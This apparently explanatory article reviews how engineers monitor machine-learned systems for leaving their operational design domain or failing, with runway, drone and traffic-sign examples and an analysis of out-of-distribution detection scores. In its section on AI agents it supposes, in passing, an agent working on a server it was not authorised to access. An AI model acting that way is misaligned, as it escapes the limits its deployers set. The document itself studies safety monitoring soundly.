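# Detecting when a machine-learned system has left its domain of use or is failing, and who is responsible

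## What counts as leaving the domain or failing, and why is it harder to tell for a learned system?

A machine-learned system is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect inputs with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until it reproduces most of those answers. Engineers call the result a model. Carmakers use models to spot pedestrians and read traffic signs, and hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans. Aviation researchers are testing them for finding runways in camera images, and many companies now use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Developers tested each system on certain tasks under certain conditions, but once in use, it usually gives an answer whether or not those conditions hold.

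Whether a system is still operating under the conditions its developers built it for is a separate question from whether its answers are right, though people tend to confuse the two. A system can give right answers outside those conditions and wrong answers well within them. The difference affects what a detector has to detect and, if someone gets hurt, what anyone could have foreseen.

### The basic terms

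The *domain of use* of a system is the set of conditions, inputs and tasks for which its developers designed and tested it. Safety engineers record the operating conditions in an *operational design domain*, or ODD, a term from the car industry. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a model that finds the runway during landing. The model's ODD has four conditions: the runway carries its usual painted markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway is visible, and it is a clear day. The cone is a list of numerical ranges, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 10 degrees of roll either way.

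The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which engineers assume the training examples come. An input that does not come from it is *out-of-distribution* (OOD), though researchers disagree about where the boundary lies. Developers normally collect training data to represent the ODD, but the two can differ considerably. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 runway training images against their own ODD and found that only about 64% fell inside it. They discarded the rest before training.

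*Model scope* is the set of inputs on which a particular model gives the correct answer. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write it as D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's answer to input x and Ω(x) is the true one. If developers retrain the model, its scope changes, even though the ODD stays the same. Nobody can list the scope of a real model, because that would take the right answer for every possible input. (A rival usage exists. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), an input is out of model scope when the model's internal representation lacks the features on which its answers normally depend. That is something an engineer can measure, but it is a different thing from being wrong.)

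A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks a system in operation and rejects inputs or outputs it classifies as unsafe. It can make a *miss*, where it lets a dangerous case through, or raise a *false alarm*, where it rejects a case the system would have handled correctly. For a model on its own, a perfect monitor would reject every input outside the model scope and nothing else.

### Three traffic signs

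*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the possibilities with a traffic-sign reader in a car built for the European market.

Suppose the car encounters a Chinese sign. This is outside the ODD, and the developers never claimed that the sign reader would work there. The system could detect this without using the image, because a position fix in Chengdu would be enough.

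Now suppose the car is in Europe and encounters a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images. The ODD covers the sign, as well as the road, country and weather, so a check on operating conditions finds no problem. But the model had too few examples to learn from, and a detector would have to identify this picture as unlike most of the training pictures.

The remaining sign is one that the model failed to learn although the data were there. Hodge and colleagues explain that this can happen because developers choose the training settings that give the best overall score, and those settings may leave one particular sign unlearned. If it is a common sign with thousands of training images, the location is right and the picture is familiar, but the answer is wrong. A detector that checks for strange places or strange pictures would miss this failure.

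Dario and colleagues divide the threats to a learned system in the same way, into conditions outside the ODD, unfamiliar inputs inside it, and errors on familiar inputs. The division is useful mainly because a monitor built to detect one of these can miss the others.

### Outside the domain and wrong are different things

A system for reading European road signs may well read a Chinese speed-limit sign correctly, even though the sign is outside its domain, because it looks much like a European one, with a black number in a red ring. The same system gets a common European sign wrong if it has not learned it, even though that sign is well within its domain.

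In the runway experiment, being outside the ODD was a poor guide to whether the model was wrong. Dario and colleagues ran their model on 2,212 synthetic test images and used the aircraft's recorded position and attitude to check whether each image came from inside the approach cone. Their published rates give the following breakdown.

| Share of all test images | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
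| Inside the approach cone | 63.9% | 15.6% |
| Outside the approach cone | 15.9% | 4.6% |

So the model was wrong on about 22% of the images from outside the cone and about 20% of those from inside it. Someone who used the cone as an error detector would have rejected more than three right answers for every wrong one and still missed about three quarters of the errors. The standard for a right answer was strict, as the predicted box around the runway had to overlap the true one by at least 70%. A looser standard would presumably lower both error rates, but it is hard to see how it would make the cone a good test of correctness.

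Familiarity is a somewhat better guide, but still not good enough. Guérin and colleagues tested what a *perfect* OOD detector would achieve, using 27 test sets and two network designs. They could simulate such a detector because they had built the test sets and knew which images were foreign. When the foreign images showed kinds of object the model had no label for, the perfect detector caught a median of just under 93% of the model's errors. The errors it missed were on ordinary images. When the foreign images were altered versions of ordinary ones (brighter, blurred, pixelated, or tampered with to fool the model), it caught a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many images that the model had classified correctly.

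Even the 93% probably overstates how well the method works. Every image without a valid label counts as an error and the perfect detector catches them all, so the more of them a test set contains, the better the score. On a road where strange signs are rare, mistakes on ordinary signs would make up a larger share of all errors, and the detector would miss a larger share. One of the networks made such mistakes even on its training images, misclassifying 127 of 50,000.

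Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should be judged only on whether it detects the model's wrong answers, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. This seems right for scoring a monitor afterwards, when the correct answers are known. The ODD still matters, because even when the model reads a Chinese sign correctly, no test evidence supports that reading, and the model may misread the next sign. Hodge and colleagues note that the guarantees in the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, no longer hold outside the ODD. A monitor that rejects a correct reading of the Chinese speed limit has therefore raised a false alarm about the model's answer, but it has also correctly signalled that the car is somewhere it should not be relied upon.

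### Faults that are not the model's

When a system misreads a sign, the fault may lie outside the model. Hodge and colleagues list several faults that change what reaches the model: a camera that produces blurred images, a worn sensor mounting that vibrates, and a software module that works in Celsius where the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. In the last case, every part may be working as its own designers intended. The remedy depends on the fault, since a faulty camera has to be repaired or replaced, while a model that never learned the sign has to be retrained.

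Leaving the domain and failing are hard to tell apart because both can reach the model only as changes in its input data. Dario and colleagues degraded their runway images in five ways (brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise), each at three levels of severity, to represent both bad weather and hardware defects. The changes did not affect the aircraft's recorded position, so a check on the approach cone could not detect them. The model was wrong on 20% of the original images, 62% of those with the heaviest defocus blur and 82% of those with the heaviest noise.

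Some faults don't show in the input. If a memory error changes one of the model's internal numbers, the model may give a nonsensical answer even though the picture of the sign is perfect.

### What a satellite-navigation receiver can check

Aircraft have long relied on components that can be wrong without anyone on board noticing, and engineers have good ways of catching some of those errors. Satellite navigation is the best example, and it shows fairly precisely what a learned component lacks.

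A receiver works out its position from its measured distances to several satellites. It has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, and each satellite supplies one equation. With four satellites, some position generally fits the measurements exactly, even if one measurement is badly off. With five, measurement errors usually mean that no position fits exactly. The mismatch is small if the errors are only ordinary noise, but usually large if one satellite is broadcasting bad data. With a sixth satellite, the receiver can also work out which one to leave out.

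The aviation name for this is receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, set out the mathematics. Scale each measurement by its expected error and write the whole list as

z = Hx + v + f

where x holds the unknowns, H describes the geometry of the satellites, v is noise and f is a fault, equal to zero when all is well. The receiver finds the best-fitting x̂ and computes the residual r = z − Hx̂, the part of the measurements that the best fit cannot explain. With n measurements, m unknowns and no fault, the squared length of r follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with n − m degrees of freedom. For five satellites and four unknowns that is one degree of freedom, and noise alone pushes the value above about 10.8 only once in a thousand checks. The designers choose how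 many false alarms they will put up with, and the threshold follows.

The method cannot detect a fault that shifts the measurements in just the way a real change of position would, because the estimated position moves to fit them and the residual stays the same. Bruvik and colleagues note that if designers assume nothing about which faults can occur, the possible undetected error is infinite. So the designers list the faults they consider possible (such as a jump in one satellite's clock), give each a probability, and set aside an allowance for rare combinations that they do not check. From this they calculate a *protection level*, a bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if the test has missed a fault. When the protection level exceeds the largest error the operation can tolerate, the system counts as unavailable and the crew turns to other instruments.

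The resulting guarantee is only as reliable as the list of faults. But the designers know what kind of error the test can miss, and they have a formula for the probability of a miss and a limit on how often one may happen.

### No equation for a pedestrian

An image classifier has no equivalent of H. The receiver can test its measurements because geometry determines how distances to known points must fit together, but no comparable law governs the pixels of a pedestrian. A pedestrian may be pushing a bicycle, sitting in a wheelchair, half hidden by a van or wearing a costume, and a life-size poster of a pedestrian is not a pedestrian. An engineer who could write a test on pixels that sorted all these cases correctly would already have a pedestrian detector and would not need to train a model.

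Dario and colleagues observe that in most cases where engineers use machine learning, they do so because they cannot write a full specification, and a model can learn from examples instead. A monitor would have needed that same specification, so the difficulty cannot be put down to carelessness. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, suggested that some vision models may be impossible in principle to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. They were more hopeful about learned planning components. This seems reasonable, because a person can write down a rule such as "keep this far from the car in front", and a computer can check it once something has correctly identified that car.

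A classifier also fails without an error message. It scores every label on a fixed list and returns the one with the highest score. Unless its designers have added a way to decline, it labels a Chinese sign with no European counterpart as whichever European sign scores highest. It performs the same multiplications and additions on any image of the right size, and no step breaks down when the model cannot handle the image. By contrast, a receiver with only three satellites and no other information has fewer equations than unknowns and cannot compute a full position.

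Engineers can sometimes use known facts about a learned component's surroundings to recover part of the consistency check that a conventional system allows. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) does this for aircraft landing. Its neural network locates the four corners of the runway in an image and gives an uncertainty for each. Nobody can write a rule for which pixels make a runway corner, but the corners' real positions are on record. The four corners give eight image coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation. The system computes the position and orientation that best fit the coordinates, projects the known corners back into the image and compares them with the network's corners, much as a satellite navigation receiver checks its redundant satellite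 measurements for consistency.

In one of their examples, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No physically plausible position of the aircraft fits both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones, so the residual was large and the check rejected the output. When they imposed the same error on their validation images, the faulty cases separated clearly from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check catches this kind of mistake, which the method is well suited to. The check relies on the network's own uncertainty figures, and if those are too large it lets more errors through. Like the satellite receiver's check, it also misses faults when the errors at all the corners are perfectly correlated, because the corners can then fit a false position perfectly. Correlated errors seem a more serious worry here than with satellites, because one network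 predicts all the corners from one image, whereas designers can at least reason about how likely several satellites are to fail together.

Most perception tasks don't have even this much geometry to use, so engineers often fall back on a monitor that is itself learned. According to Guérin and colleagues, the builders usually have no examples of unsafe inputs, so they fit a description of the training data and reject whatever falls outside it. A simple version draws boxes around the network's internal values for the training images and rejects any input whose values fall outside them. Averaged over Guérin and colleagues' 54 test scenarios, a monitor of this type caught 75% of the model's errors. It caught 77% after they removed the training images that the model got wrong, which had been stretching the boxes. About a third of the alarms were false in both versions.

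A learned monitor, like the model it watches, has its own training data and errors, and nobody can write its full specification. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore consider a monitor feasible only if engineers can find a region of operation that is safe, large enough to be useful, and easier to vouch for than the model. Nobody yet knows how to find such a region for "the picture shows a pedestrian", but one may exist for "the car is in Europe and it is not snowing", because a person can write those conditions down and an instrument can measure them.

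## Can a system check that conditions are still those it was designed for?

Checking that a car is in Europe and that it isn't snowing takes no machine learning. A satellite fix settles the location, and ordinary temperature and precipitation sensors settle most of the rest. A monitor for an ODD extends this to a longer list. Engineers write down the attributes that matter, set a permitted range for each, find a sensor for each, and compare the readings with the ranges while the system runs. If x_i(t) is the reading for attribute i at time t, and a_i and b_i are its limits, conditions are acceptable when

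a_i ≤ x_i(t) ≤ b_i for every i.

This kind of monitor raises an alarm if even one reading is out of range. Comparing readings with their limits is trivial, so how well the monitor works depends on the conditions listed, the limits set for them and the quality of the sensors.

### From a list to a running check

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose a more systematic way to identify the conditions that matter than trying to think of them all. Their example is a car that parks itself after the driver has left it at a handover point. They start from what the car has to be able to do. Detecting an obstacle depends on the weather, lighting, sun angle and road layout, so these become the broad headings. Then they take a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian behind another object,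 and work backwards through a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the events that could cause it, alone or in combination. At the bottom of the tree are measurable conditions, each with a unit and a set of bands. For example, rain is light below 0.25 cm an hour and heavy from 0.77 cm, and the worst of the five fog grades is visibility under 60 metres.

The weather and the vehicle's own speed are fairly obvious conditions to specify. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) add the health of the system itself, which is easier to forget. Designers have to decide whether the model should still work after a sensor has failed or a control surface has been damaged, and write down their decision.

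Engineers then have to turn the list into a program. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues list the attributes in a text file, each with a lower and an upper limit. A converter turns every limit into a trigger, which sets off an alarm when a reading crosses that limit. Engineers can also set warning limits inside the hard ones to give a pilot some notice before the aircraft leaves its ODD.

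Some attributes must first be defined in terms of sensor measurements, since no instrument measures "light rain" directly. The same paper describes a specification language in which an engineer can define light rain as a droplet size below 1 and a rain rate below 2, in whatever units the sensors use. Other attributes may have no suitable measurement. An ODD can include "cobblestone", for example, but it might be difficult to find a sensor that distinguishes cobblestone from concrete.

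### The runway ODD in practice

Much of what an ODD lists can go unchecked, as with the runway detector of Dario and colleagues. The easiest of its four conditions to check is that the aircraft is inside the approach cone. The cone limits distance and roll, and it also requires a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side, pitch between level and 8 degrees nose-down, and yaw within 10 degrees. On a real aircraft, satellite and inertial sensors could supply all six numbers.

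That was also the only condition their monitor checked. The ODD requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor could not check this because the dataset held no information on weather or lighting. An airport database could presumably show whether the runway has the usual painted markings. The requirement that the whole runway be visible is harder to check. Position and attitude determine whether the runway lies within the camera's field of view, but not whether fog or a parked vehicle hides part of it. Checking that requires finding the runway in the image, which is the same task the model is meant to perform.

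The 7,868 training images (64%) that passed as inside the ODD were known only to be inside the cone. The images came from Google Earth Studio, a tool for producing synthetic aerial views. The weather in them was probably fine, but nobody could confirm this from the data. The other 4,344 images failed the only available test, although the dataset was made for this task. Without that test, the team would have trained the model on images from positions they had ruled out.

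The images that Dario and colleagues kept showed little variety. After they set some aside for validation, the 6,410 left for training showed only 22 runways. The ODD covers any runway with the usual markings, so a runway that looked unlike all 22 would still pass every check on operating conditions, as the rare European road sign would.

### The German flight tests

Torens, Jünger and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have also tested an ODD monitor in flight. Their paper, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), concerns an air taxi that must not land while anyone is on the landing pad. A neural network checks images from a downward-facing camera for people. In the tests, in October 2022, a six-rotor drone stood in for the taxi and mannequins for the people.

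The ODD had four attributes. The drone had to be between 20 and 50 metres above the ground, since from higher up a person covers too few pixels. It had to fly no faster than 10 metres a second, to avoid blur. The camera had to point within 10 degrees of straight down, because tilting it changes what a person looks like. And the drone had to stay inside a *geofence*, a virtual boundary on the map, which kept trees, cars and houses out of the picture. The team based these limits on their training data and engineering judgement.

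Each attribute had its own sub-monitor, which took its readings from a flight controller rather than the camera. The controller gives altitude relative to a standard mathematical model of the Earth's shape, so to get height above the ground, the software had to look up the terrain height on a map and subtract it. A separate monitor checked properties of the image such as brightness. A software switch combined the results and treated the network's detections as trustworthy only if both monitors detected no problem. The operator on the ground saw the results drawn onto the video. The monitor had no link to the autopilot, so an alarm could not have stopped a landing.

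The team flew twelve flights and deliberately broke the limits on six of them, for instance by flying at 80 metres, flying at 15 metres a second, or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled 587 of them, chosen at random, by hand.

| | All labelled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that matched a mannequin) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
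| Recall (share of mannequins the network found) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The network did much worse in the conditions its designers had excluded, as one would hope. But the researchers did this filtering after the flights, on recorded images. The excluded flights were also well outside the limits. Most of the flights inside the ODD were at 40 metres and the next height up was 80, so the results support an upper limit but are little evidence of whether 50 metres is the right one.

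Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, and an ODD monitor can do nothing about those misses. Torens and colleagues point out that a drone could hover and take several images. This would help if the misses were independent from one image to the next, but a network that misses someone in deep shadow will probably miss them again a second later. The last 20 metres of every landing are also outside the ODD, so the network has to finish checking for people before then, and something else has to detect anyone who walks onto the pad afterwards.

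### Learning the boundary from simulated failures

In all these cases, people chose the limits. Torfah and colleagues have proposed learning them instead, by running the finished system in a simulator to find the conditions in which it fails. Cluitmans's bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (2025), restates their definitions and tests a variant.

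The method treats the system as a black box. Engineers write down a safety requirement φ, such as "no collision", and choose a set of observations that the car will also have on a real road. They also choose a number of time steps d, which is how far ahead the monitor should look. Write τ for the full history of what the car has done and met so far, and obs(τ) for the part of it that the monitor can see. An observed history σ is then inside the ODD if

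for every τ with obs(τ) = σ, and every continuation τ′ of d steps, the combined history τ·τ′ satisfies φ.

Because the condition must hold "for every τ", two situations that look identical to the car's sensors both count as outside if one of them can end in a crash within d steps. This kind of ODD also differs from a written one, because its boundary depends on where the whole system starts to fail, not on the conditions anyone planned for or tested. That makes it closer to model scope, applied to the entire car and a short time into the future.

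Nobody can work out this set exactly for a real car, so the method approximates it:

1. Simulate many drives and cut the observations into short windows.
2. Label each window according to whether the car broke the requirement d steps later.
3. Train a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the readings, to predict the label.
4. Run the simulations again with this monitor, collect the cases it got wrong, add them to the training data and retrain.

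Doing this in a simulator helps because the simulator holds the true state of the world. The survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that the requirement can refer to events the system cannot observe. The labels can therefore depend on the true distance to a pedestrian, while the monitor learns to use only the car's sensor readings. It also helps to predict when the car will leave its ODD, because a car that brakes only after leaving may brake too late.

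Cluitmans tested decision-tree monitors in three simulated scenarios, each with one moving car and one parked car. In the simple scenarios, there were very few collisions and the alarm rate stayed stable. As the scenarios became more complex, the monitors fitted the training runs too closely and raised alarms far more often than the collisions warranted. One student project with one type of classifier is limited evidence, but these problems appeared with only two cars on an otherwise empty road, which is about the easiest kind of driving. Monitors trained this way also can't learn to expect hazards that the simulator leaves out, such as skidding on black ice.

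### What the rules miss

Designers who set a range too narrowly may find out quickly. Kaakai and colleagues imagine a take-off system with a speed limit of Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed during take-off. If the designers forgot about cargo aircraft, the monitor will raise alarms during normal operation and someone will ask why. But if designers leave an attribute off the list, the monitor will raise no alarm for data that falls inside every listed range, even if they would have excluded that data had they listed the attribute. Kaakai and colleagues call such data *novelty*. The DLR mannequins, for example, stood upright on base plates. A person lying on the landing pad would satisfy all four of the ODD's ranges, whether or not the network had learned to recognise someone lying down.

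The monitor may also have no sensor that measures a given attribute. On the last DLR flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres a second with the camera pointing straight down, all within its limits, but its pictures were blurred. Detecting the blur required checking the input images, which had far fewer sharp edges than normal, rather than the flight conditions.

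Conditions that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable in combination. A system may work in rain, at dusk or at 60 km/h, but perhaps not in all three at once. In a definition that Torens and colleagues quote, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency lets the range for one ODD attribute depend on the value of another, but someone still has to find out which combinations to exclude. Even the parking example, with its bands for headlights, ambient light, rain, fog, snow and speed, has 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 combinations, without counting the sun or the road surface.

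Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance deal with this by training a decision tree on simulated runs, and the tree does pick up interactions. At a vehicle lighting level of 80 lux, the car is outside its ODD when the sun angle is below 0.19, but inside it when the angle is higher and the car is doing 40 km/h. Some of the other rules look wrong. Two of them classify a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain in opposite ways. If the fog figure means visibility in metres, as it does in their table of attributes, another pair puts the car inside its ODD in thicker fog and outside it in clearer air. This seems more likely to be an accident of the particular simulations than to have a physical reason. A reader can at least spot the problem. Dario and colleagues say rule-based monitors have the advantage that engineers can verify and certify them, which is much harder when the rule is a few million numbers.

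Finally, the monitor may depend on the thing that has failed. The DLR geofence and height checks used the same position estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the software also looks up the terrain in the wrong place, so a single fault can corrupt both checks. Torens and colleagues left independent hardware for the monitor out of their study, though they say it matters for certification. The runway system could have a similar problem if an airline wants camera-based landing as a backup for satellite navigation, because a cone check that relies on satellite navigation will lose its input when the backup takes over.

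Kaakai and colleagues describe errors, such as a mix-up of units, that move data into the ODD, where it is hard to distinguish from normal data. For example, a height of 40 feet recorded as 40 metres falls within the DLR range of 20 to 50 metres, although the aircraft is only 12 metres up, below that range.

### A domain for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose language model accepts any text, and an AI agent that uses one can attempt almost any task on a computer. Neither has an obvious counterpart to operating conditions such as altitude and rainfall. Instead, the developer usually lists forbidden uses in a usage policy, and the deployer usually sets an authorised scope, which is the set of files, accounts and systems that an agent is allowed to access.

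Neither a usage policy nor an agent's authorised scope is an operational design domain (ODD), because both define what a system is permitted to do, not what it does reliably. A usage policy may permit questions about Portuguese inheritance law even though nobody has tested the model on them. An agent can also make errors in a spreadsheet it was authorised to edit, or competently carry out a task on a server it was not authorised to access.

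Still, authorised scope is the part that most resembles a written domain with rules, and deployers can check it in much the same way. Suppose a company allows its invoice-paying agent to read one folder, pay suppliers on an approved list and spend up to €500 at a time. The software that carries out the agent's actions can check each one against these limits beforehand, without using machine learning.

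These rules also share the weaknesses of ODD monitors. They may allow an agent to read the payroll file and to email outsiders, but doing one after the other could be a serious leak. A monitor that relies on the agent's own description of what it is doing can be misled by the agent's errors, just as an ODD monitor can be misled by a failing sensor it shares with the system it monitors. The rules also don't test whether the agent can correctly handle a particular invoice, such as one with a handwritten correction and two currencies.

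One reason to require developers to write down a domain for such models, whether or not the law does, is that without one nobody can say that a system has left its domain. Users also need a stated domain to interpret test results. If a developer reports 95% accuracy, a hospital needs to know which tasks, languages and kinds of patient notes were tested before it can tell whether the figure applies to its own wards. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) argues that every piece of software has an operational design domain as a result of its design, whether or not anyone has defined it. If that is right, a system still has limits when its developer declines to write them down, and its users will discover them instead.

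The argument against writing a domain for a general-purpose model is that people buy it because it can help with tasks its developer never thought of, and a list of tested tasks would leave out much of what makes it valuable. Free text also has no natural ranges to set limits on. A developer who had to write a domain would be tempted to write "general assistance with text", which excludes nothing. An accurate list of tested tasks would be so short that users would ignore it, and they would often get good answers when they did. Even *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution*, which states that an ODD always exists, acknowledges that it may be hard to determine precisely in advance for a system with learning elements.

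This objection seems fairly convincing for the developer of the underlying model, but much less so for the organisation that deploys it. The invoice company needs to define a domain only for invoices, not for language in general, and it can list the document types, languages, currencies and amounts on which it has tested the agent. The developer could still publish which tasks it has tested, without claiming that the list is complete. That would at least show deployers what the developer's evidence covers and what they need to test themselves.

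Even the invoice domain is harder to enforce than to write down. Software can compare an amount with €500, but no sensor can detect whether a document is an ordinary invoice or something odd that resembles one. That depends on the document's content, and the obvious way to check it is with another learned model.

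## Can a system recognise inputs unlike those it was trained on?

A learned check usually reduces each input to one number, its *score*, and rejects the input if the score falls below a threshold. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores. Most are computed from the internal values of the network that does the system's main task, such as telling cats from dogs, because those values are already available. Builders rarely have strange inputs to train the check on, because they can't collect a representative sample of inputs they haven't anticipated.

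### Grading a detector

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one input at random from the training distribution and another from outside it. AUROC is the probability that the familiar input gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, write it as

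AUROC = E[ 1{r(x) > r(x′)} + ½ · 1{r(x) = r(x′)} ]

where x is the familiar input, x′ the foreign one and r the score. E is the average over all such pairs, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. If three cats score 9, 7 and 4 and two aeroplanes score 5 and 2, the cat comes out ahead in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient for comparing methods, but a system in use needs one. Papers therefore often also report FPR95, the share of foreign inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%.

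### Four common scores

Two of the common scores use the classifier's *logits*, the raw numbers it computes, one for each label. The classifier returns the label with the highest logit. The other two scores use its *features*, the numbers in the layer just before the logits, which summarise the picture. Below, f_k is the logit for label k and z is the list of features.

| Score | Formula | Low when |
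|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max_k [ exp(f_k) / Σ_c exp(f_c) ] | no label is far ahead of the others |
| Energy | T · log Σ_c exp(f_c / T) | all the logits are low |
| Mahalanobis distance | −min_c (z − μ_c) S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)ᵀ | the features are far from the average for every label |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | −‖z − z_(k)‖ | few training examples have similar features |

T is a constant, often 1. In the Mahalanobis formula, μ_c is the average of the features over the training images with label c, and S is a matrix that shows how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. Dividing by S measures distance in units of normal variation. If the features vary independently, a difference of 3 from the average adds 9 to the squared distance for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but 0.09 for one with a standard deviation of 10. In the last row, z_(k)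 is the k-th closest training example, and designers choose k.

Now show an aeroplane to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs, and suppose that it computes a logit of 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The softmax probability of "cat" is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹) = 403.4 / (403.4 + 2.7) = 0.993

so the picture passes as a cat with 99.3% confidence. The two probabilities have to add up to one, and "aeroplane" isn't on the list. (Whether 99.3% is an honest figure even for real cats is a matter of calibration, which is a separate problem.)

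The energy score for the same picture is log(403.4 + 2.7), or about 6.0. If ordinary cats produce logits of around 16 and 11, their softmax probability is also 99.3%, because softmax depends only on the gap between the logits. Their energy is about 16, however, so the energy score can distinguish the aeroplane from them. If ordinary cats produce logits of around 6 and 1, neither score can.

### A different question

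Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these scores measures what a detector needs. Logits show how clearly one label beats the rest, and features show whether the network's summary of the input is unusual. Neither reliably shows whether the input came from a different distribution, because a classifier learns only what helps it with its own labels. For example, training a network to tell cats from dogs can teach it about ears and muzzles, but doesn't push it to learn a feature for wings, so its summary of an aeroplane can be much the same as its summary of a cat.

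They showed this with a small network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which classified 95% of its test pictures correctly. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and when it was given pictures of dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

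Three labels is an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They gathered foreign images from three sources: other kinds of object, textures, and a nature-photography collection. For each combination, they trained a simple classifier, which they call an Oracle, on the features of both familiar and foreign images. Even with this advantage, which a real detector never has, the Oracle couldn't cleanly separate the two groups on the harder foreign sets.

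Li and colleagues treat the Oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC as an error that no feature-based detector can avoid, which is a little too strong. Their Oracle is linear, so it can divide the features only with a flat boundary, and a curved one might do better on the same features. But the practical detectors scored well below even the linear Oracle.

Much of that gap came from features unrelated to the difference between familiar and foreign images. When the researchers restricted the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions in feature space, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. They needed the foreign images to choose those directions. In one network, the directions that worked best for unfamiliar objects made the score worse at detecting textures and nature photographs, so an engineer can't choose one set and rely on it for every kind of foreign image.

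Scores based on logits also have problems. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and a photograph of a dog on a sofa should split a classifier's confidence between "dog" and "sofa". When Li and colleagues tested how well the scores separated such photographs from foreign ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures caused the opposite problem. The networks classified them as confidently as ordinary photographs, and the detectors did about as well as chance. Across 14 networks and three foreign sets, the maximum softmax probability let through an average of 66.5% of foreign images at the 95% setting.

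They found something similar in language. A network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another was right on 96% of its usual test pairs. On pairs from a different collection, built from image captions, all four logit-based scores let through about 95%, no better than guessing. However, that collection uses the same three labels as the training data, so the network could have been right about many of those pairs, and letting those through would have done no harm.

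### Attempts at repair

Engineers often train several networks, an *ensemble*, and look for inputs on which they disagree. The reasoning is that the networks will agree where they had plenty of data and differ elsewhere. In symbols,

H(E[p(y | x, Θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, Θ))] + I(Y; Θ)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and Θ stands for the networks' varying internal numbers. The left side is the total uncertainty about the label. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and the second is their disagreement.

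Li and colleagues object that disagreement between models shrinks as the training set grows, even though adding a million more cat images to a training set of cats would leave an aeroplane just as unfamiliar. They tested this with a related technique that treats the last layer's weights as uncertain and averages over their plausible values. As they added training data, detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

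Their argument is easiest to make for a single layer, because enough data will determine its weights. Large networks can give the same outputs on every familiar input and still give different outputs on unfamiliar ones, so an ensemble of them may still be of some use. But their outputs are not guaranteed to differ for the aeroplane.

Another remedy, *outlier exposure*, adds foreign examples to the training and penalises the network for being confident about them. The training procedure minimises

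L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

where ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, u gives every label equal probability, and α sets how much the foreign examples count. It improved detection on most of the foreign sets that Li and colleagues tried, though not on handwritten digits, which look very unlike the photographs they had used as outliers. It also had a price. On altered pictures of familiar objects, or pictures of them from other sources, accuracy fell by more than 10%. A network trained to be unsure about a wide range of unusual pictures also becomes less accurate on unusual pictures that it could have read correctly.

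Adding a "something else" label has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The label could work for a deployer who knows what the odd inputs will be, such as a company that keeps receiving delivery notes mixed in with its invoices. It is less promising on a road, where odd inputs are harder to predict.

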